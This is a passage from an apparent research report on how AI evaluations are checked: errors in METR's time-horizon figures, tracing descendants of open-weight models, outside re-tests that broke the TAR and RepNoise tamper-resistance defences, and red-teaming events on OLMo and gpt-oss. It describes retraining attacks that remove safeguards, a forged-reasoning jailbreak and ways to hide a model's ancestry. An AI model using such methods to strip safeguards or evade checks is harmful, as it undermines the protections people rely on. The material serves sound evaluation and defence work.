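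A shallow curve raises the horizon of a strong model, because the model passes most of the tasks and the program has to extend the curve to find where success drops to 50%. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. The curve reaches 50% at eight hours if $\beta$ is 1, but at 9.3 hours if $\beta$ is 0.9, a 17% longer horizon from the same results. For weak models, the error tended to lower the horizon.

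METR fixed the program on 3 March by making $C$ so large that the penalty has no practical effect. The horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, which means the old figures had been up to 25% too high. METR didn't need to rerun any model or time any person again, because the mistake came after both tables, but it had to recompute the 50% and 80% horizons. In an earlier note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) had pointed out that the two horizons are not fully independent, since both come from the same two-parameter curve.

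METR's change log and *Progress Report* (2026) both list the correction, but they don't name the person who found the mistake, and neither does Barry's note. It is unclear whether an outsider who checked the public code helped find the mistake.

### What critics could check

METR publishes its analysis code and the results of individual runs, so outsiders can repeat the calculation or change it. Critics had used the task-level results before the correction. *How to game the METR plot* argued that important estimates rested on just 14 samples. It also showed how badly the curve fitted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and on none lasting two to four. The model's published horizon was 59 minutes because its failures on longer tasks lowered the whole curve.

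In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. His estimates also predicted held-out results better than METR's method.

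In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the other table, which contains the human times. METR treats these times as exact, although some come from only a few people and others are guesses. Accounting for this uncertainty widened the horizons' margins of error by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time, which is calculated from the horizons, changed by less than 10% in every version. That makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they grow.

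ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the times for those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could be wrong too. Checking this requires data that METR has not published, which ErnestScribbler asks for in the post. Outsiders also can't read most of the tasks, because METR keeps about 85% of them private so that developers can't train on them. Outsiders can therefore check the arithmetic but mostly have to trust METR's descriptions of what the models were asked to do.

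METR's checks suggest that the mistake was smaller than the remaining uncertainty. Barry recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the top model at the time, in several ways.

| Change to the calculation | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None (corrected method) | 12 hours |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
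| Use only the private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |

The strangest result is in the second row, where giving the model credit for easy tasks it failed lowers its horizon by a quarter. This happens because a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. The adjustment for human times is rough, and Barry warns against relying on it.

All of these results fall within the official margin of error, which Lee (2026) gives as five to 66 hours in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Using the uncorrected figure would have made little difference to a reader who knew that range, but it could have misled one who compared two models by their exact horizons. By May 2026, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable with its current tasks.

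Changing the tasks affected some models' results more than the mistake did. In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, removing 15 old ones and revising 53. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR labelled the two versions and published the data for both. It recalculated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available. Readers can check only the old records for those models.

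### What a complete lineage leaves open

A lineage shows how somebody made a number, but not whether the test measures the right thing. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that the people who set the human times are a small, biased sample. Reanalysis can show how much the sampling problem might matter, as ErnestScribbler did for part of it, but it can't make the tasks more like ordinary work. Similarly, the records behind Heron's 31% could be perfect even if the 200 requests were harmless or looked nothing like what a real attacker would ask.

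The records can also be wrong about what happened. In one of their HELM comparisons, Batzner and colleagues found that the official settings called for five answers to each question, but the saved file had only one. In another, the official answers from the model Pythia were all blank and scored zero. Pythia had started each answer with a line break, which HELM treated as the signal to stop, so the software cut off everything after it. The blank answers were visible in the shared format, but to find the cause, the researchers had to go back to HELM's lower-level files, which a tester with less storage might have deleted.

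Missing runs are harder to detect. Suppose Heron's tester draws ten different sets of 200 requests, runs the attack on each and publishes only the highest rate. If the true rate is 31%, the best of the ten will be about 36% on average. Every file behind that 36% can be genuine, with the right checksum and settings, and a second tester who repeats the run will get much the same result. Someone who draws new requests will probably get a lower rate but might attribute the difference to chance.

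The usual remedy is preregistration, in which the tester publishes the plan, including the number of runs, before testing begins. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to such a plan, and Reuel and colleagues found it empty for all 635 benchmarks. With an open-weight model, a suspicious reader can at least rerun the attack on fresh requests, whereas a closed model's developer would need some other way to prove that its records are complete.

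## Establishing which model was tested

A test result applies to the exact model the tester ran, and a name is often not enough to identify it. "Llama 3.1 8B" may mean Meta's original, its chat version, a copy compressed to fit on a laptop, or one of the many versions other people have retrained. Someone who reads a published attack success rate and downloads a model with the same name may get one that behaves quite differently.

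### How one release becomes thousands

People fine-tune a released model for a particular job, merge it with other models by combining their weights, compress it, or remove its safeguards. They often start from a version that somebody else has already altered. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face to models that have been altered at least twice.

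10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) surveys versions of open-weight models with the safeguards deliberately removed. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, people posted 3,471 original versions of this kind on Hugging Face, along with 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges. Most people who made originals left the compression to others, and three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies. One of those accounts has since disappeared from the site, but other copies of the models remain in circulation. A tester may therefore find that the page a paper cites is gone, but that what looks like the same model is available under another name.

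One widely used tool accounts for many of the altered versions. Its creator said in May 2026 that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models since its release the year before, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. His count of models is hard to reconcile with 10a Labs' monthly average, which implies that only about 1,500 originals were made, by any method, in the four and a half months after the tool came out. His count runs to a later date, which explains some of the difference, and he may also be including compressed copies.

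Other counts depend on the labels searched for. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported over 6,000 "abliterated" models on Hugging Face in May, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) reported more than 6,500 in July, using three labels instead of one. These figures count pages, and several pages can hold the same weights.

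The same weights can behave differently when a hosting company runs them. Many testers rent access to open-weight models from these companies, which may store the weights with fewer bits, use a different chat template, add a system prompt or cap the length of answers. Beyer and colleagues' tests on one Llama model showed how much settings like these can change an attack's success rate. A tester who uses a host should name it, give the test date, and list whatever settings the company discloses.

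### Checksums and declared ancestry

Matching checksums are the best evidence that two testers have the same file. The testers should also compare checksums for the tokenizer, the chat template and the configuration files, because a change to any of these can alter the model's answers even when the weights are identical.

A mismatch is much less informative, because saving the same weights in another format changes the checksum, and so does removing the model's refusals. A tester can tell these cases apart by loading both files and comparing the weights. If the copy is compressed, she can compress the original with the same program and settings and check whether the resulting weights match. A hosting company's customers can't do any of these checks because they never receive the file.

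When the files differ, the next place to look is the model's page. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the parent model in a tag called "base_model", which *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses to count the descendants of leading open models. The tag is easy to check and covers a huge number of models, but uploaders can omit it or get it wrong. 10a Labs could not identify the original model behind 6.3% of the entries in its collection, mostly repackaged copies with invented names. Even a correct tag identifies only the parent, not how someone modified it. For 21% of the safeguard-stripped originals, the page's metadata did not include the technique used.

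### Inferring ancestry from the models themselves

If the declared ancestry is missing or doubtful, researchers can look for traces of the parent model in the weights or the answers. Some developers plant a watermark, a hidden pattern meant to survive copying, but Casper and colleagues report that ordinary compression, fine-tuning or merging can make current watermarks undetectable. Statistical tests, which need no preparation by the developer, can estimate whether two sets of weights came from independent training runs. Testing a single pair takes little compute, but mapping a whole site like Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons.

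Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, a paper for the USENIX Security conference, combine evidence from weights and answers. Their test needs the weights of the suspected parent, $\theta_P$, and of the suspected child, $\theta_C$. It also needs the weights that the parent started from before its own training, $\theta_0$, and a set of probe questions. From the three sets of weights they build another model:

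$$\theta_\Delta=\theta_0+\theta_P-\theta_C$$

The difference between the parent's and child's weights, $\theta_P-\theta_C$, captures what fine-tuning changed, and adding it to the starting weights gives a model that can answer questions. If the child was derived from the parent, the knowledge retained in the child and the knowledge lost from it should together account for the parent's knowledge.

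For language models, the researchers ask the parent, the child and the constructed model 300 questions and collect five answers to each question from each model. The parent's own encoder converts all the answers into numbers, and a small trained network condenses them into one vector per model. A second trained network combines the vectors of the child and the constructed model. The score is the cosine similarity between this combination and the parent's vector, which measures how closely their directions match. Across the kinds of model they tested, true parent-child pairs generally scored above 0.7 and unrelated pairs mostly below 0.2.

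The test identified 97% of true relationships in a family of Llama 3.1 8B models and wrongly matched 2% of unrelated pairs. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the figures were 99% and 1%. The test did about as well on 20 more models from four other families. An earlier method that compares only weights identified about 80% of true relationships in both the Llama and Qwen families, but wrongly matched 33% and 21% of unrelated pairs, respectively.

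These results are less useful to an outside tester than they look. Testing whether a model descends from Llama 3.1 8B itself requires Llama's starting weights, which Shang and colleagues could not get. They instead used the released model as the starting point and tested for descent from particular fine-tuned versions of it.

A low error rate can also mislead when true relatives are rare. Suppose a tester checks 1,000 models, ten of which are real descendants. At the Llama rates, she will find nearly all ten but also get about 20 false matches, so about two thirds of her matches will be wrong.

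The test gets weaker in several situations:

- **Distant generations.** In one family of image classifiers, scores peaked at 0.83 to 0.88 for parents, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents and 0.39 to 0.45 for great-grandparents.
- **Distillation.** Here someone trains a new model to imitate the old one's outputs. The new model may have a different structure, so nobody can subtract its weights from the parent's. The researchers' workaround is to distil the suspect back into the parent's structure first. With image classifiers, this caught 76% of the best imitations and 36% of the worst.
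- **Heavy pruning.** Deleting a large share of the weights hides the ancestry of language models more than that of classifiers, though deleting half of them also badly damages the model.
- **Overwritten behaviour.** Someone who knows the probe questions can train a language model to answer them like an unrelated one. Fresh questions largely solve this.

Merged models are a further difficulty. Casper and colleagues note that existing methods mostly assume a single parent, and that nobody can yet reliably measure how much each of several parents contributed.

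### The other models behind a model

A model can depend heavily on another without inheriting its weights, because developers now routinely use existing models to write training examples, filter web pages and grade answers during training. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) built ModSleuth to trace these connections. It uses an AI agent, Claude Code, to read a developer's papers, model pages and training code, and records each model or dataset that contributed, with the supporting passage. It then repeats the process for each model and dataset it finds.

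A paper may refer to a model as "Olmo 3 32B" where the code points to one specific version. ModSleuth attaches the paper's claim to the most specific name that the evidence supports, and flags conflicts between sources for review.

Adhikesaven and colleagues ran ModSleuth on four unusually well-documented releases: Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, DR Tulu and SmolLM3. It found 1,060 connections that a second model confirmed from the cited sources, while the best of four general-purpose AI systems found 314. Some chains of connections were eight steps long. In a wider count of 1,654 confirmed connections, only 28 involved inherited weights, which a "base_model" tag is meant to record. Another 350 involved operations on training data, usually a model generating, rewriting or filtering it.

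The true number of connections is probably higher, because ModSleuth can find only what developers have published. A model with few known ancestors may have others that its developer didn't disclose. The agent and the checker are both Claude models, so they may make the same mistakes.

### Training on relatives of the test

One of the connections ModSleuth found affects how to read Olmo 3's published score on IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model follows instructions a program can check, such as a word limit. Before reporting that score, Olmo 3's developers used constraints from IFEval, and from the training portion of a related benchmark, to write practice prompts for the model.

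Because the model was trained on the kinds of instruction that the test contains, its score may overstate how well it follows other kinds. The score is also hard to compare with that of a model without such training. A search for copied questions could easily miss this training, because it does not use the test questions themselves.

Developers disagree about how to handle this. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super on data derived from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and then reported its score on that benchmark. For another model, Nemotron-Cascade, Nvidia removed training examples from any software project that appears in the same benchmark.

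Safety tests have the same weakness if a developer bases refusal training on the categories in a public collection of harmful requests. Testers can check for this by adding new requests that don't follow those categories.

### When the judge is a relative

Shared ancestry can also distort the scoring. Olmo 3's developers used Qwen3-32B to generate some of its training data and to grade some of its answers during training. Suppose a tester then uses Qwen3-32B to compare the safety of Olmo 3 and an unrelated model. Olmo 3 has already learned to produce answers that Qwen3-32B scores highly, including any bad answers that it tends not to flag. If Qwen3-32B therefore flags fewer of Olmo 3's harmful answers than of the other model's, Olmo 3 will look safer even if the two are equally harmful.

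Adhikesaven and colleagues raise this kind of bias as a risk and cite earlier work on models that favour their own writing, but they did not measure it, so its size and direction in safety tests are uncertain. An unrelated judge is hard to choose because, in their data, Qwen models contributed directly to the training of 167 other models and datasets, and Llama models to 157. Checking the judge against human labels for each model is more practical.

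### When a result carries over

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared the safety of eight public versions of Llama-3.2-1B with that of Meta's official chat version, using several collections of harmful requests and a scale on which 100 is safest. The versions ranged from 17.5 points less safe to 6.2 points safer, with an average drop of 4.9 points. The least safe was Meta's own model from before chat training, whose name differs from the chat version's only in lacking the word "Instruct".

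Labels were a poor guide to the size of the change. A version labelled "abliterated" lost 1.9 points, while one trained to write code lost 3.1. In a second family, based on Qwen3-1.7B, safety did not fall on average. The researchers picked these models by hand and included some deliberately unsafe ones, so the averages don't describe fine-tuned models in general. The results still give good reason not to assume that a descendant is as safe as its parent.

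How much a tester can reuse depends on what has changed:

| Version | What carries over from the original's test |
|---|---|
| Same checksums and same settings | The whole result, apart from small differences between runs |
| Same weights on an unfamiliar host | Little about refusals until the tester repeats part of the test there |
| Compressed copy | A rough expectation, which the tester should check on the same requests |
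| Fine-tuned or merged version | Not the success rate; it needs a new test |
| Version with safeguards removed | Knowledge scores, approximately, but not refusal rates |

Evidence that a model is unsafe applies to its descendants more reliably than evidence that it is safe. A jailbreak that works on the original is worth trying on its descendants, but one that fails on the original may work after someone fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose. If someone can make the original harmful with little effort, a safer descendant does not remove the danger, because anyone can still tamper with the original. Specialised training data may also have given a descendant dangerous knowledge that the original lacked, so a new test should cover what the model knows as well as what it refuses.

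## How outside review works and what it has caught

Community review ranges from reading a paper closely to rerunning all of its attacks. The best-documented example concerns TAR and RepNoise, two defences that were supposed to keep a model safe after a hostile user retrained it. Their developers had released the defended models and code, so other researchers could test the same files.

### Re-testing TAR and RepNoise

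TAR trains a model against simulated attacks. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tested it against 28 retraining attacks and reported resistance for up to 5,000 steps (weight updates). RepNoise instead pushes the model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise, which should leave an attacker less to recover. Its developers reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after retraining on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

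Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), a team from Princeton and Google, then repeated some of these tests in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used the published models and mostly kept to attacks that the developers had said their safeguards could resist. They also contacted both groups of developers to check their own implementation of the methods.

Qi and colleagues first tested the order of the training data. Training software normally shuffles its examples, but RepNoise's original code had shuffling turned off, so every run gave the same result. With shuffling off, they reproduced the published result. They then turned it on and ran the attack five times with different random seeds. At two of the learning rates (which set the size of each update), the worst of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama 2 model after the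 same attack. The published figure was within the range of the five runs, but it was a poor guide to the results for other data orders.

For TAR, outside reviewers repeated three of the published attacks five times each and measured the results with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%.

| Test | Score on the biology questions |
|---|---|
| Undefended Llama model | About 70% |
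| TAR model before any attack | About 25% |
| Three attacks, as published | No recovery in two, about 45% in the third |
| The same three attacks, best of five runs | Above 60% in all three |

Taking the best of five is fair to the defence because an attacker can do the same. The average of the five would be more relevant to a user who retrains a model once and weakens its safeguards by accident.

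Qi and colleagues also replaced the developers' training programs with the standard one from Hugging Face and kept the main settings the same. The attacks became more reliable against both defences, and the RepNoise model was as vulnerable as the undefended one. The programs differed in small ways that a paper might not mention, such as which parts of each example counted towards the training error.

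The researchers looked into why some attacks on TAR had failed. The first few updates were so large that they seem to have damaged the model. When the researchers changed the schedule so that training started with smaller updates, the attack consistently recovered the biology knowledge. TAR may therefore have been protecting the model largely by making the start of training unstable, a problem that people who train models know how to deal with.

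The scoring method also affected the results. The usual test gives the model a bare question and checks which of the four answer letters it rates most probable. TAR's first public model scored about 25% this way. Qi and colleagues then put the same questions inside Llama's chat template. The model tended to answer in sentences, so they had GPT-4o and, separately, human readers identify the option it had chosen. Its score rose above 45% without any retraining, which means it had kept much of the knowledge that TAR was supposed to remove.

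Retraining on harmless data also suggested that the models still held the harmful knowledge, since unrelated text should not restore knowledge that is gone. A hundred harmless examples were enough to restore much of the RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions. TAR's biology score largely recovered after retraining on text that its developers had chosen for the model to remember.

Tamirisa and colleagues had already reported in the original TAR paper that LoRA, the retraining method that needs less compute, largely broke the defence. But only two of their 28 attacks used LoRA, and the main table gave an average over all of them. If 26 attacks left the score at 27% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be about 30%, and the defence would look successful even though two attacks had broken it.

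The re-test also measured a wider range of ordinary abilities than the original evaluation. The undefended model scored 74% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while TAR's second public model scored 5% and often produced nonsense. The TAR model also complied more often with other kinds of harmful requests. On one collection, it complied with 19% of requests, up from 4% for the undefended model, perhaps because the extra training had weakened the original refusals.

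### How TAR's developers responded

Tamirisa and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in August 2024 and the latest revision in February 2025. The original abstract said that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". In the version published at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, they changed "thousands" to "hundreds" and no longer concluded that tamper resistance is "a tractable problem", but that progress on it is "possible" (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2025).

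The re-test may have caused these changes, but the developers were also finding problems themselves. In October 2024 they announced in their code repository that the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary knowledge had contained a lot of biology. They removed the biology data and released a second model. According to Qi and colleagues, the developers did this independently, after the outside tests on the first model were finished. The testers could no longer extract the second model's knowledge by using the chat template, but it garbled its answers to harmless biology questions much more often than the first model had.

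Tamirisa and colleagues responded to the re-test in an appendix. They confirmed that TAR's resistance to 1,000-step attacks depends on the order of the data, and they traced their earlier, steadier results to a fault in Hugging Face's data-loading software, which had replaced their chosen seeds with a default one. As a result, the test attacks had used only data orders that had already appeared in TAR's training, which made the defence look more reliable than it was.

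After correcting this, they found that TAR's resistance still held for 500 steps under nearly all their attacks. They ran each attack with three seeds and reported an average biology score of 35% afterwards, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model. The abstract's new wording, "hundreds", fits the corrected results much better than the old wording did. The appendix doesn't explain the change, and the conference's reviewers could also have asked for it.

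Even with the correction, the original claim does not hold. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The narrower claim is still useful because researchers can compare the next defence with it.

### Claimed and re-tested resistance

TAR fits a wider pattern reported by Casper and colleagues, in which papers on defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but the best defences have withstood only several hundred steps in tests by other researchers. Casper's co-authors include Peter Henderson, who worked on the re-test, and Dan Hendrycks, who worked on TAR, so this view is not limited to the critics.

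The two figures use different units, so the gap between them is hard to measure. At 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples is about 313 steps, so a paper's claim of the first and a re-test's finding of the second could agree completely. For TAR, both figures are in steps, and the claim fell tenfold, from 5,000 to about 500.

Studies from 2026 mostly support the pattern. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) found that six defences usually delayed harmful retraining without preventing it, although one held up on one model. Kuo and colleagues got around TAR and another defence without retraining the model. TamperBench's broader search also found no defence that both withstood every attack and kept the model useful.

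### Papers, repositories and issue trackers

ICLR accepted both the TAR paper and the re-test for its 2025 conference. This can happen because conference and journal reviewers mainly judge whether a paper's experiments support its claims, and they rarely have the time or computing power to rerun them. Nobody could have found the seed problem by reading the paper, because its authors believed they had varied the seeds.

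Rival researchers provide another kind of review when they compare a new method with older ones. The TAR paper tested RepNoise this way and found that, after five retraining attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 74.5% of the time against the RepNoise model and 72.5% against a model with ordinary refusal training. The two were built on different versions of Llama, so the small difference means little, but RepNoise showed no clear benefit. These comparisons are common and take little extra work, since researchers have to run them anyway. But researchers benefit when the older method does badly, so they have little reason to look for its best settings.

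Replication repositories hold the code and data needed to repeat a study. Qi and colleagues published theirs, so a reader who doubts the re-test can run it on the same public models. Many code repositories also have an issue tracker, a public list of bugs and questions that anyone can add to. It is a good place to report problems like the seed problem, which could affect every project that uses the same software but which a journal might consider too small to publish. However, no referee oversees an issue tracker, and the code's maintainers can close a report without fixing anything.

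### A flaw-reporting event: OLMo at DEF CON

Organisers can also gather reviewers in one place. In August 2024, 495 people at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), they filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

The organisers defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope. They deliberately wrote documentation that claimed too much, and participants tried to prove it wrong. A panel from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety-science organisation, judged whether each flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the documentation. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't show the panel only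 the failures.

Most reports failed the panel's first check, usually because the participant had found one example of a known kind of failure and the panel wanted evidence of a pattern. A single bad answer from a model that samples at random may be a rare accident. During the first day, the panel therefore introduced a $50 prize for an interesting single prompt and a $500 prize for a systematic failure. Participants responded with many individual jailbreaks, and by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying $50 for those.

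One security engineer was frustrated first by the high standard and then by the new limit on jailbreaks. After several conversations with the panel, he learned to demonstrate more general failures. He earned $2,350, almost a third of the total paid out.

The event also exposed a problem in the organisers' set-up. A second model, WildGuard, was supposed to stop harmful prompts and answers. While going through the reports, the panel discovered that when WildGuard flagged something, the software prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of sending a fixed refusal. OLMo sometimes answered anyway. The participants had not known this. Many of their reports therefore described a weakness in how the organisers had connected the two models, which would not necessarily affect someone who connected them differently.

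The panel's decisions affected OLMo's documentation because a winning report had to show that users needed clearer information about the model. McGregor and colleagues drew up improvements for future events, including a public list of successful reports and a way for participants to label answers as safe or unsafe themselves.

The tools influenced what people found. Most of the successful reports came through a simple web page, although the organisers had planned it only as a warm-up. The alternative was Inspect, UK AISI's testing framework, which could run many prompts automatically. A winner who wrote about the event for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, thought Inspect gave a big advantage to anyone willing to learn it.

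The 200 reports cannot show how often OLMo fails, because people chose what to test, the rules changed partway through, and the prizes rewarded failures. An event like this is better for finding problems that somebody can then measure with a fixed protocol.

### A prize contest: OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a much larger contest a year later. It released two open-weight models on 5 August 2025 and offered $500,000 in prizes for finding problems in the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. That model can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, so people could take part without renting expensive hardware.

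The rules, as summarised in *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, let each team submit up to five distinct issues. Teams had to describe how they found each issue in enough detail for others to reproduce it, and upload their findings as data files. They could also include a program that repeated the attack. According to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement from the German research centre MCML, more than 5,900 people took part, and MCML's team finished in the top 20 of over 600 teams.

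Several of the successful entries concerned the reasoning that gpt-oss writes before it answers. The MCML team studied weaknesses in safeguards that depend on this reasoning. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by another participant, ndurner, singled out an attack that used forged reasoning about an invented policy to bypass the model's rules on whose instructions to follow. Holistic AI, one of the ten winners, concluded that companies need to test whole systems of AI agents as well as the models inside them. That conclusion is reasonable, but Holistic AI sells software for such testing.

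The prize-winning teams presented their work at a closing symposium. It is unclear what OpenAI changed in response. Other researchers can run the published attacks on the same weights and use them to test new defences.

Weedon (2025) pointed out in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that the contest rewarded "novel" vulnerabilities. Rewarding novelty makes sense for a company that wants to learn new things about its model, but it gives people no reason to check existing results. A careful re-test like the one of TAR and RepNoise would probably not have won a prize.

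### Where to send a report

Someone who finds a flaw outside an event has to work out who to report it to. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that many researchers did not know which ones existed. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Four of the systems belonged to model developers and covered only the developer's own products, while the other eight accepted reports about any AI system.

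People who report a flaw also have to notify other affected organisations themselves, because the organisations that receive reports do not share them by default. Someone who discovers a jailbreak that works on many models may need to fill in a different form for each developer. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave other details to a free-text box. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, because a flaw may affect only some modified versions.

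Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and built a flaw-reporting form that can send one report to several organisations. It has six required fields and shows further questions depending on the type of flaw. This should save time for people reporting flaws, but someone still has to act on each report. For an open-weight model, that could include the original developer, hosting companies and everyone who has published an altered version.

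### Weaknesses of community review

The re-test of TAR went unusually well, and TAR got much more attention than most results do. The developers had made a clear claim and published their files, the reviewers were experienced, and the two groups talked to each other.

Qi and colleagues chose TAR and RepNoise partly because the developers of these defences had said clearly what they should withstand and when they would fail. Vaguer claims are harder to disprove, so researchers who make them may escape this scrutiny. Attention was also uneven at DEF CON, where the vast majority of reports were about filtering harmful content, although the documentation made claims about all common uses of a language model. Automated tools such as Jailbreak Foundry make it easier to cover neglected models, unless they are too large for outsiders to run.

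The work is also poorly paid. The DEF CON prizes averaged $37 per report, or about $15 per participant. OpenAI's fund averaged roughly $800 per team, but most teams won nothing. Serious re-testing usually depends on people who already have a salary or a grant. Some of TAR's reviewers worked for Google, and one had a grant from OpenAI. Companies that mainly sell access to closed models could benefit if the safeguards on open ones look weak. There is no sign that this incentive influenced the re-test, and sceptical readers can check the results using the public code.

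Volunteers may not know enough to judge the most dangerous answers. The panel at DEF CON had experts in AI, computer security and law, and it still struggled to decide which answers were truly harmful. TAR's developers had claimed that a model's biology score would stay low, and Qi and colleagues could disprove this without being biologists, by showing that the score had risen from 25% to over 60%. They could not show that the model would help someone make a weapon, because the questions only stand in for that kind of knowledge. Developers need specialists to find out how dangerous a model is, and those specialists may have to work in private, as METR did when it carried out a confidential review for OpenAI.

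Developers usually have no duty to reply to criticism. Governments are starting to require reports of AI incidents, and Longpre and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act as an example. They use "incident" to mean an event that has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy, so a flawed evaluation would not normally count. A developer's silence matters less when the weights are open, because critics can publish a test that anyone can repeat. However, people who download the model may never see the criticism if the developer doesn't add it to the model's page.

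Outside reviewers can also be wrong. When the DEF CON panel spot-checked the data behind the reports, it found several whose data contradicted their conclusions. A sound criticism can also go out of date. The chat-template result applied to TAR's first model but not its second, so anyone who repeats it has to say which model they mean. Reviewers can reduce these errors by sharing their results with developers before publication and by releasing complete records and code.

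McGregor and colleagues suggest screening participants by their past success, and say that in a commercial setting they would block people whose claims did not match their data. This would save a panel a lot of work, but it could also exclude beginners who would have improved. At DEF CON, the security engineer who won the prize for the greatest body of work had begun with reports that the panel rejected.

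## Comparing independent assessments of the same open model

Several outside groups examined GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, and reached different conclusions. Two of them assessed both its abilities and its safeguards: the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and the nonprofit SaferAI, whose findings The Next Web summarises in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Both found the model a few months behind the best American ones. But CAISI found that it refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, while SaferAI found that it refused none of the hacking or biology tasks it was given.

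### Access to the models

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. It warns that tests run through Z.ai's service or other hosting companies may give different results, especially for safeguards. CAISI used a version with 8-bit weights because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. It checked its set-up by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks.

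They also used the settings that Z.ai recommends, including a special prompt for mathematics. Without that prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on the mathematics tests. On one of them, it scored 98.6% with the prompt and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97.1%, so leaving the prompt out would have reversed their order.

Access to the closed models was less equal. As in the Kimi K3 assessment, CAISI measured their abilities with the system-level safeguards switched off. SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model kept refusing, according to The Next Web. SaferAI presumably had no access to an unfiltered version. Any outsider can get the open model, but fairly measuring how far it trails a closed one may require special access from the closed model's developer.

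### How capable GLM-5.2 is

CAISI rated GLM-5.2 equal to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking. That makes it about six months behind overall and four months behind on hacking. SaferAI's "few months" and AISI's estimates of four to seven months for the same model are consistent with these figures.

Other evaluators found a smaller gap. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports that the model scored about the same as GPT-5.5 on GDPval-AA, one of the firm's agent benchmarks.

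CAISI's own scores suggest how these results can all be right:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: science questions (public) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing software (public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| CTF-Archive: hacking puzzles (public) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| ExploitBench: turning browser flaws into attacks (public) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
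| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

An evaluator who ran only the science questions would think GLM-5.2 had nearly caught up. Artificial Analysis measured 89% on the same questions, close to CAISI's figure, so the two evaluators get similar results when they run the same test.

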